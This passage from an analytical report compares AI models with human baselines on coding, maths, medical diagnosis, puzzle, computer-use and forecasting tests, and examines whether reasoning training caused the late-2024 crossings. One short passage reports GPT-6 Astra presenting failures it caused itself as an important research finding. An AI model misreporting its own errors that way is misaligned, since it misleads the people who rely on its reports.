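2. The model wrote 1,162 programs for each problem, and a learned scoring function ranked them.
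3. OpenAI ran up to ten of the top-ranked programs on the full set of tests. If any passed, the problem counted as solved.
4. Because scores depend on speed, OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the problem with the same number of failed submissions.
5. It converted o3's places in the contests into a rating, by much the same method as *CODEELO*.

The paper lists how many of the 1,162 programs were correct for each of the 102 problems, so we can estimate how much the extra attempts helped. The last column of the table below gives the rating at which a person would be expected to solve the same number of problems, based on the problems' ratings.

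| What o3 submits | Problems solved | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| One program chosen at random | 46 | 2100 |
| Ten programs chosen at random | 62 | 2500 |
| The top-ranked program only | 62 | 2500 |
| Up to ten top-ranked programs | 73 | 2800 |

The ratings are rough, since the bottom row is about 100 points above OpenAI's own figure, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is about 700 points. A rating of 2100 is still at about the 96th percentile, but far below the top 200 contestants.

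The ranking was good at finding rare correct programs. For one problem rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, yet o3's first submission passed.

o3 also had better feedback than human contestants get. During a contest, people see results only from a preliminary set of tests and may learn afterwards that their program failed the full set. OpenAI's method let o3 try again after failing the full tests. This probably made little difference, because the preliminary tests catch most errors, and o3 needed more than one submission on only 11 of the 73 problems it solved. OpenAI also left out a contest because it included an interactive problem that was inconvenient to grade. LiveCodeBench Pro later found that models were weak at such problems, so leaving out the contest may have helped o3 slightly.

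OpenAI estimates that o3's rating would have been higher if it had been based on the model's real speed instead of imputed solving times. With enough chips, o3 could have attempted every problem at once.

### Time limits

Even when people and models get equal time, the result can depend on how much time they get. RE-Bench is a set of seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents had therefore passed the experts by 2024 at the latest on the two-hour test, but had not yet passed them on the 32-hour test.

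Part of AI agents' advantage on short tasks is speed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete successfully. A person may spend much of a two-hour session learning to understand an unfamiliar problem. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, performed about as well as a 24th-percentile expert when both had eight hours.

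Agents have since improved greatly on RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists success rates of 1% for o1-preview, 19% for o3, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. The experts' twofold lead on the 32-hour test is probably out of date, but *RE-Bench* gives no human success rate, so these figures do not show when agents caught up with the experts.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models' conditions became more like the students' within a year. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 in 2024, enough for a silver medal, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the systems needed days of computation. In 2025, a Google system read the problems in ordinary language, worked within the students' time limit and scored 35, enough for gold.

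OpenAI's system also scored 35 in 2025. It worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, and only 26 of the 630 contestants outscored it, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*. Three former medallists graded its proofs. Margondai and colleagues give more weight to Google's result because it was officially certified, whereas developers graded most of the other well-known crossings themselves.

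### Doctors without search engines

Sometimes the people face tighter restrictions than the models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. Another AI model, which has the full case file, supplies the answers.

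The 21 doctors, who had a median of 12 years' experience, diagnosed 20% of their cases correctly. GPT-4o scored 49% and o3 scored 79%. Microsoft's system, which has one model play a panel of five doctors, reached 85.5% at its most accurate setting.

Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, AI models or other online sources. The cases are published online, so the doctors could otherwise have looked up the answers, but the ban also removed tools that doctors normally use. All 21 doctors were generalists, who would often refer patients like these to a specialist. The researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry, and they spent an average of 12 minutes on each.

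We can estimate the effect of the search ban from a Google study that used similar cases. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which 20 clinicians read written case reports and listed possible diagnoses. Their first ten included the correct diagnosis in 34% of cases without help and 44% after they had used search engines and other standard resources. Google's model, working alone, reached 59%. Search and the other resources therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between the unaided clinicians and the model.

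If search added the same 11 points in Microsoft's study, the doctors would average about 31%, still below GPT-4o. The best doctor would rise from 41% to about 52%, just above GPT-4o but far below o3. This is a rough estimate, because Google's clinicians saw the whole case report and could list several diagnoses.

Spending does not explain the models' lead. The tests and visits that o3 ordered cost an average of $7,850 per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors, but a budget-limited version of Microsoft's system reached 80% for about $2,400 per case. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation. The doctors were tested on cases drawn from the 56 most recent, most of which were published after the models' training data ended, and the AI systems tended to do better on these 56 than on the full set.

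The right human comparison is harder to settle. Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare AI with one doctor or with a hospital's team of generalists and specialists. They argue that no single doctor could master such a wide range of cases. They did not test a team, so there is no date for when AI passed one.

### Human teams on FrontierMath

*How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the 2025 contest at MIT in which Epoch AI tested eight teams of four or five people on 23 problems, 70% of them at research level. The contest is the source of the 35% human score. Each team had at least one specialist. The teams could write code and search the web but could not use AI. Epoch AI offered prizes of up to $1,000 to motivate them.

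The average team solved 19% of the 23 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium thinking setting, solved five, or 22%. Its lead was less than one problem, and each of the five was also solved by at least one team.

Epoch AI points out that the 35%, which combines all the teams' answers, in effect gives people eight attempts and the model one. But the average of 19% is probably too low, because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects. Epoch AI therefore puts the human score on these problems at 20% to 30%, which is close to the model's score. It also thinks people might do much better with more time. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite one.

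The contest had a different mix of difficulty levels from the full benchmark. Adjusting for this raises the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same adjustment predicts 37% for o4-mini, which scored 19% on the full benchmark, so it isn't reliable. Epoch AI expected models to clearly pass a human baseline of 30% to 50% by the end of 2025, about eight months after o4-mini's release.

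### How far stricter conditions move the dates

The table estimates how much later models reached a human level when their conditions were closer to people's.

| Human level | Looser conditions | Stricter conditions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the informatics olympiad | 10,000 submissions: o1-ioi, September 2024 | 50 submissions: o3, announced December 2024, released April 2025 | 3 to 7 months |
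| Silver at the mathematical olympiad | Days of computation and expert help: July 2024 | Students' time limit: by July 2025 | Up to 12 months |
| Top 200 on Codeforces | Ten submissions chosen from 1,162 programs: o3, December 2024 | One attempt without tools: not reached by June 2025 | More than 6 months |
| Best doctor in Microsoft's study | No search for the doctor: GPT-4o, May 2024 | Estimated effect of search included: by o3's release in April 2025 | Up to about 11 months |

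The Codeforces estimate uses the LiveCodeBench Pro results, in which the best model's rating was only 2116 as of June 2025. The models were tested under stricter conditions than human contestants, who can run their code and submit again. The estimate for doctors assumes that no model before GPT-4o would have beaten the best doctor.

Delays of 3 to 12 months matter much more for graduate science questions, where the crossing took about two years or less, than for chess, where it took decades. But stricter conditions can also delay the start of a crossing, as they did on MATH. With only one attempt per problem, o1-preview might have fallen below the median Codeforces contestant. Measured by announcement date, the start would still not move much, because OpenAI announced o1, which it rated 415 points higher, on the same day.

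### Whether conditions should match real use

Some may object that equal conditions are the wrong standard. If a model can cheaply make a thousand attempts, that is an advantage, and limiting it to one attempt hides what it can do. In Microsoft's study, running the model cost about 15 cents per case, far less than the medical tests. Firestone's point that different minds may need different conditions also supports this view.

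The value of this advantage depends on whether someone can check the answers easily. On the problem where six of o3's 1,162 programs were correct, it would take an average of about 194 random attempts to get a correct program. If each attempt cost 15 cents, the total would be about $29, which is cheap if automatic tests can identify the correct program. If a person had to spend ten minutes reviewing each program, the reviews would take about 32 hours. A good ranking method avoids much of this work, which is why the 62 problems that o3 solved with its top-ranked program are a better guide to unsupervised use than the 73 it solved with up to ten.

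Repeated attempts can also be expensive or slow. Stanford HAI reports that even o1 was nearly six times as expensive as GPT-4o and 30 times slower.

Anyone who argues that models should be tested as they are used in practice should also give people their normal working conditions. Doctors can look things up and refer patients to specialists, and researchers can spend weeks on a problem. A test that gives the model a thousand attempts but denies the doctor a search engine matches real use only for the model.

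The right conditions depend on what the comparison is for. Someone deciding whether to use AI for a task should compare the model, run as they would run it, with people working as they normally do. For testing whether the human range is narrow, it is better to match the human and machine tests as closely as possible, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine* recommends. Researchers should also keep the models' conditions the same throughout a crossing. Otherwise, giving later models more attempts could make the human range look narrower than it is.

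## Tests on which models stayed below or inside the human range

In late 2024, o1 was outscoring specialists on graduate science questions, but the best models still did worse than ordinary people at everyday trick questions and at using a computer. In forecasting contests, models later overtook typical participants but still trailed the best ones. Many of these gaps had closed by late 2026.

### Tests that people find easy

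| Test | Human score | Early model score | Best score found for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 77% average, 98% panel | About 5% (2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles) | 62% of attempts | Under 5% (2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 100% | 0.37% (early 2026) | 100% |
| SimpleBench (trick questions) | 83.7% | 41.7% (2024) | 81.9% to 86.6% |
| GAIA (questions for AI assistants) | 92% | 15% (2023) | – |
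| OSWorld (computer use) | 72.4% | 14.9% (2024) | 90.2% |
| Household robotics | Close to 100% | – | 12% |

The ARC-AGI puzzles need no specialist knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o solved about 5% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024. That December, an early version of o3 solved 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation, so whether it beat the average crowd worker depends on how much it was allowed to use. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists at least ten entries at exactly 98.5%, which suggests that the last few puzzles are faulty or unusually hard.

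Margondai and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts at ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, taking a median of 2.2 minutes. Frontier models scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2% in June 2026, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. Both 2026 scores are well above the typical person's, but essentially every puzzle can be solved by at least some people, so models have not quite matched a human panel.

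ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The score depends on how efficiently a player learns the rules, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. At the launch in early 2026, people could solve all the games and no leading model scored above 0.37%, according to Lao Guo's Learning Space. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% on 2 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Wasted moves lower the score, so some of the increase may come from models using fewer moves in games they could already finish.

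A model can score well on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and still score poorly on ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026, a smaller model called Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first, 81.7% on the second, and 2.55% on the third.

SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many with a trick in the wording. It lists o1-preview at 41.7%, the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 62.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 76.4%. By mid-2026, Claude Fable had reached 81.9%, just under the human average of 83.7%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives 86.6% for Fable 5.1 in September, but Tabbit could not recheck the original result.

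The human average is too imprecise to show which model passed it first. It comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so its standard error is at least 2.5 points, and neither Fable score is clearly different from it. Epoch AI compares the models' remaining mistakes to human cognitive biases. For example, some models advise walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Epoch AI's impression is that such mistakes are getting harder to find and that models would often catch them during a longer task.

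GAIA tests AI assistants on conceptually simple questions. In 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. Margondai and colleagues note that newer systems have improved substantially.

### Computers and robots

OSWorld tests whether a model can carry out ordinary tasks on a computer by clicking and typing. People who did not know the software completed 72.4% of the tasks. The technology site Greverse lists Anthropic's models at 14.9% in October 2024, 28.0% in February 2025 and 72.5% in February 2026, so they went from about a fifth of the human score to matching it in 16 months. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the best agent at 90.2%.

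Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a harder version with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. In one independent run, Claude Opus 5 earned 68% of the available credit but fully completed only 31% of the tasks, according to Steel's *OSWorld 2*. If it had a 68% chance of passing each checkpoint independently, it would complete only about 2% of tasks with ten checkpoints. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, so the model is fairly dependable on some kinds of work and poor at others.

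Robots remain far behind humans. Margondai and colleagues cite a 12% success rate on real household tasks, nearly all of which an ordinary adult could do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that robots struggle in unstructured environments, but calls self-driving vehicles a notable exception because companies have deployed them widely with promising early safety records. In 2017, Alexander used driving as his example of a skill on which machines seemed stuck within the human range.

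### Forecasting contests

The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests in which developers enter bots, which are usually language models with added software for research and combining forecasts. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals. A negative score means the professionals were ahead.

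| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score is based on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the correct outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they gave it 99.7% as much.

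The professionals' lead grew during the first year, even though models were improving. Small changes in the lead mean little because the questions and the bots change every season. But the lead fell from 20 points to about one between mid-2025 and spring 2026, a much larger change than the later one, which was not statistically significant. The remaining lead of 0.26 points is not significant either. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

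Only a team of the best bots matched the professionals. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Among individuals, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer 2026, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

On ForecastBench, a forecasting test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, models had overtaken typical members of the public by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities, so lower is better) of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accuracy. In July 2026, the institute announced that models had likely matched superforecasters. If these dates mark when models reached the bottom and top of the human range, models took about nine months to cross it, or somewhat longer if they had passed the public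 well before October 2025.

Whether a bot beats the typical forecaster depends on who counts as typical. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a bot run by Metaculus came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But everyone who beat it was among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and its rank of 33rd put it in the lower half of that group.

The parity result may also be weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price in a prediction market. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. If good forecasters mostly stay close to the price, it will be hard to distinguish excellent forecasters from competent ones with this test. The Metaculus contests offer some independent support for parity.

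### Optimisation contests lasting days or weeks

In AtCoder's heuristic contests, competitors write programs for problems such as planning delivery routes, where nobody knows the best possible answer. Short contests last about four hours and long ones last one to two weeks, during which people test and improve their programs. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025) is a benchmark built from 40 of these contests. Models and people receive a performance score for each problem, usually between 0 and 3500.

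| Contestant | Average, short contests | Average, long contests | Problems with at least 1600 | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 547 | 636 | 0% | 936 |
| o4-mini-high | 866 | 808 | 0% | 1194 |
| o3-high | 1116 | 946 | 5% | 1456 |
| Average human | 1252 | 1257 | 23.8% | 1414 |

OpenAI's o3 had a higher AtCoder rating than the average human but a lower average performance. AtCoder's ratings reward risk-taking, so one excellent result can raise a contestant's rating a lot. Imajuku and colleagues recommend judging AI by average performance instead. On that measure, o3 was 136 points below the average human in short contests and 311 below in long ones.

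An average can also hide uneven performance. With repeated refinement, some models did exceptionally well on certain problems but were less consistent than the experts across different types. The scores in the table come from a setting without long refinement, which puts models at a disadvantage against people who had days to improve their work. OpenAI won at AtCoder in July 2026, but in the other kind of contest, where each problem has an exact solution, so the win does not settle whether models have caught up.

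### Ordinary work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has also tested models on its employees' regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders check each piece of work against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model.

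A model that meets 65% of the criteria may have done less than 65% of the work, since it may have met the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person checking the report would have to notice the mistake and repeat the experiment.

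*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, which put them inside the human range on that task, between a contractor and an employee. The other tasks have only one human standard, so a model that falls short of it could be either below the human range or inside it.

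### How the choice of tests shapes the record

Some tests deliberately target models' weaknesses. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* explains that the questions were meant to be fairly easy for people but still hard for the models of the time. A low first score on such a test is weak evidence of how often models fail at everyday questions in general.

This kind of selection can also make later progress look faster. Suppose a model gets 90% of everyday questions right, and a researcher builds a test entirely from the 10% it gets wrong. That model would score zero on the test, while a second model that is no better overall but makes unrelated mistakes would score about 90%. Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect would usually be smaller, but some of the rise in scores on such a test may come from new models making different mistakes.

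Other tests are just within the reach of experts. Epoch AI says reasoning benchmarks usually consist of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do within several hours, but models cannot yet do. Researchers have little reason to publish a test that models already pass, or one so hard that every model scores zero for years. They therefore tend to publish tests that models are about to pass, which probably makes crossing times look shorter than they would on tasks chosen another way.

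Researchers also remove tasks once models master them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The later finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore applies only to the tasks that remained. If the chart task had stayed in, models might have met the standard on at least one task. Whole benchmarks are also replaced with harder versions, as happened with ARC-AGI-2 and OSWorld 2.0. People will lead on some tests at any given date, but these may not be the same tests as a year earlier.

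Defenders of these tests can answer that if researchers can keep finding simple tasks on which people beat the best models, the models still lack something that people have. This is a fair point, but it became weaker in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 had separated people from models almost completely, but the best models matched people on it within months.

### What a broader sample of tasks would show

A sample that avoided these effects would need a list of all the tasks people do and a rule for how much each one counts. Weighting tasks by the time people spend on them would bring in a lot of cooking, cleaning and childcare, which robots mostly can't do. Weighting them by wages would make office work count for more. Either sample would also include tasks machines have done better than people for decades, such as arithmetic.

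The Remote Labor Index comes closer to such a sample than most benchmarks. It uses freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare an AI agent's work with the professional's. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that the best agent in October 2025 produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer agents also had better supporting software.

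These scores are far below the near-parity that models had reached on GDPval by late 2025, although both tests compare AI with professionals' finished work. But they are rising quickly, from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months, or about 2 units in log-odds. At that rate, agents would match or beat the professional on half the projects by early 2027. This extrapolation is rough because it uses only two points, but it suggests that progress on these projects is a year or two behind progress on GDPval.

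Another broad test, Agents' Last Exam, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. The College Fix's *Far from human level* reports that every agent scored 0% on its hardest tier. That tier is again a selected sample, and the same researchers say agents can do a meaningful fraction of professional tasks.

Some benchmark designers think a representative sample is the wrong goal. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design and biology, and deliberately left out government and real estate. They argue that many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their approach is sensible for tracking commercial value, but it can't measure how evenly AI is crossing the human range.

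### Whether the gaps will last

Margondai and colleagues call the frontier of AI ability "jagged". They argue that models have passed experts on well-defined tasks that are easy to grade, usually within one to two years, while people keep advantages in four areas. They acknowledge that these advantages have been shrinking from one benchmark to the next.

- **Long tasks.** Agents completed about 30% of the tasks in a simulated software company in a 2024 study, and models running a simple simulated business sometimes fell into loops from which they never recovered.
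- **New kinds of problem.** The main evidence is the low scores on ARC-AGI-2.
- **Knowing when they are wrong.** Models tended to state 80% to 100% confidence however accurate they were.
- **Learning and physical action.** Children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train language models on thousands of times as many. Robots still fail at most household tasks.

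The paper's evidence that humans handle new problems better than AI was out of date when the paper appeared in July 2026. Its chart of human advantages lists AI's score on ARC-AGI-2 as 4.9%, but Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2% in June. GPT-6's result on ARC-AGI-3 in September weakens the case further, because players of those games have to work out the rules themselves.

The forecasting results are also evidence against a lasting gap in calibration. Metaculus' scoring heavily penalises forecasters who are confident and wrong, so badly overconfident bots could not have tied with professionals. However, judging the chance of an election result is a different skill from noticing a mistake in one's own work, and the experiment that GPT-6 Astra misread at Epoch AI shows that models can still fail to notice their mistakes.

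The gap on long tasks looks more like a delay. Margondai and colleagues discuss a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Under that model, the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. The length of task that agents can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a 70-fold increase takes about six doublings, so agents would become 99% reliable at a given length of task roughly three and a half years after reaching 50%. If people are that reliable, they will stay ahead on tests that require consistency for years after agents first reach 50%.

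Learning from experience may be a more persistent problem. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models play the same complex board game repeatedly. As of July 2026, they showed little sign of improving with practice the way people usually do. An employee can apply feedback from one attempt at a task to the next. Difficulty doing this may be part of why models that do well on separate, self-contained questions still fall short on Epoch AI's own work.

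Forecasts that a gap between models and people will last have a poor recent record. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people at forecasting social and political questions, and suspected that such models might be unsuited to the task. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he judged that they were close to top human performance. By then, bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. Robotics has not made comparable progress in a single year, and at 12% on household tasks, it is further below ordinary people than language models were on OSWorld in early 2025.

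## Whether reasoning training explains the crossings of late 2024

Models passed expert baselines in science, mathematics and programming within about three months in late 2024. The table dates each crossing by the model's announcement.

| Test | Human baseline | First model to pass it | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | OpenAI's experts, 69.7% | o1-preview, 73.3% | September |
| GPQA Diamond | Original experts, 81.2% | o3, 87.7% | December |
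| MATH | Olympiad medallist, 90% | o1, 94.8% | September |
| MMLU | Estimate for experts, 89.8% | o1-preview, 92.3% (single attempts, OpenAI's models only) | September |
| AIME | Top 500 US students | o1, 13.9 out of 15 (1,000 attempts per question) | September |
| Informatics olympiad | Gold medal, about 360 points | o1-ioi, 362 (10,000 submissions per problem) | September |
| Codeforces | Top 200 contestants | o3, 2724 | December |

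OpenAI also described o1 as the first model to be competitive with human experts on MMMU, a test that combines text and images. The model scored 78.2%, compared with 69.1% for GPT-4o.

Every model in the table is an OpenAI reasoning model, and the company announced them all on two days, 12 September and 20 December. The seven crossings are therefore closer to two independent observations than to seven, and anything else new about these models could also explain the crossings.

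Some results from the same months do not belong to the cluster, because models without reasoning training also outperformed the experts. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview sets of medical cases that GPT-4 and doctors had already worked through. On one set, o1-preview earned a perfect score for clinical reasoning on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for senior doctors, but GPT-4 had already reached 47 of 80 without reasoning training. The team also tested o1 on the records of 79 real emergency patients. At the first assessment, o1 listed the correct diagnosis or a very close one for 65.8% of them, while two doctors did so for 54.4% and 48.1%, and GPT-4o also outperformed the doctors.

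### How accuracy changes with training and thinking time

OpenAI's main evidence for reasoning training is a pair of charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME. One shows accuracy rising smoothly as OpenAI uses more computation for reinforcement learning, and the other shows it rising as the model uses more computation to answer. Both charts use a logarithmic scale for computation, so steady gains require repeatedly multiplying the computation. The charts don't show what the same computation would have achieved in pre-training.

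In the December results, extra test-time compute alone took o3 from just below the average crowd worker's score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to well above it, though ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* calls the higher-scoring run quite expensive.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a more detailed account of reasoning training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a pre-trained model called DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it with reinforcement learning alone, without human-written examples of reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. An automatic check gave each answer a reward *r*, and the training algorithm compared it with the rest of the group:

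*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an *A* of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. The model trained this way, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME during training, and its answers grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length.

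This method depends on the quality of the base model. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward for accuracy, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will get at least one correct answer in 16 attempts about 15% of the time. With a 10% chance, this rises to 81%. A better base model can therefore learn from more hard problems, so the effects of improving the base model and of reasoning training may multiply.

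### Models built on the same base

The best available evidence comes from comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Only R1 had the full reasoning training, which combined reinforcement learning with worked examples. The table gives DeepSeek's results for both models and for the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model.

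| Test | Human baseline | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 69.7% and 81.2% | 65.0% | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| MMLU | 89.8% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| MATH-500 (a subset of MATH) | 90% | 78.3% | 90.2% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces rating | About 2700 (top 200) | 717 | 1134 | 2029 |

On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored above OpenAI's experts, but V3 did not. R1-Zero scored higher still, at 75.8%. None of the three reached the original experts' 81.2%. In log-odds, after correcting for guessing, the gain from V3 to R1 is about 0.7 units, or roughly six months of progress at the pace of 2023 and early 2024. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 is about 1.5 units, or 14 months at the same pace.

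The gain in programming was much larger. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Zheng and colleagues rated V3 at 557 and R1 at 1442, a gap of 885 points. In DeepSeek's own test, both models' ratings were nearly 600 points higher, but the gap was almost the same, at 895. By OpenAI's figures, o1 was 865 points above GPT-4o. Under the rating formula, an 885-point gap means R1 should finish ahead of V3 in more than 99% of contests.

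Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained much less. Zheng and colleagues rated it at 804 in its ordinary mode and 992 when it reasoned at length. Both modes use the same trained model, so the 188-point difference comes only from thinking for longer. They rated its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 617. If reasoning training is the main difference between the two versions, that training added 187 points.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* also finds a roughly even split for Claude, using a different method. Epoch AI estimated how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, then calculated how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match o1. The central estimate for Claude was about ten times, with a range of 1 to 100, although reasoning training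 probably added less than 20% to the total training compute. Epoch AI stresses that these estimates are highly uncertain, partly because outsiders have to guess which models share a base.

V3 is also an imperfect control. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained it partly on the output of an earlier version of R1, built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5. V3 may therefore have gained some of the benefits of reasoning training, and if so, the gap between V3 and R1 understates the effect. This could also help explain how V3 reached 90.2% on MATH-500, 12 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An update to V3 in March 2025 raised its LiveCodeBench Pro rating from 557 to 984, closing nearly half the gap with R1. The update came out after R1, so it may have benefited from the same methods.

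### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

If reasoning training caused the late-2024 crossings, progress should have sped up across many tests when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks
- METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, on a logarithmic scale
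- an index of mathematics tests, from school competitions to research-level problems
- an index based on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third was a line that could bend once. The other five allowed progress to speed up continuously, and the steepest of them rose to infinity at a finite date.

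A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so the researchers fitted each curve to the early results and measured its errors on results from the next six months. They then added one more result to the fit and repeated the process.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated. Across those three, the two-line model did best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump in performance and then improving about two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the continuously accelerating curves also did well on individual measures. The evidence that progress accelerated is therefore stronger than the evidence that reasoning models caused a sudden change.

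Results on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training. But there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could easily have missed a change.

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, found that progress on the index had risen from about 8 points a year to about 15. It dated the change to April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1. This seems to count against reasoning training, but a sudden jump in scores could have made the estimated date too early. If progress ran at 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped by three points when o1-preview came out, and then ran at 15 points a year, straight lines fitted to the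 two periods would meet in April, even though nothing changed that month. The analysis dated the acceleration on METR's time horizon to October 2024.

The split between reasoning models and others also reflects more than one change. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more test-time compute and long chains of thought at about the same time. Developers may also have put most of their effort into reasoning models from then on, which would make other models' progress look slow by comparison.

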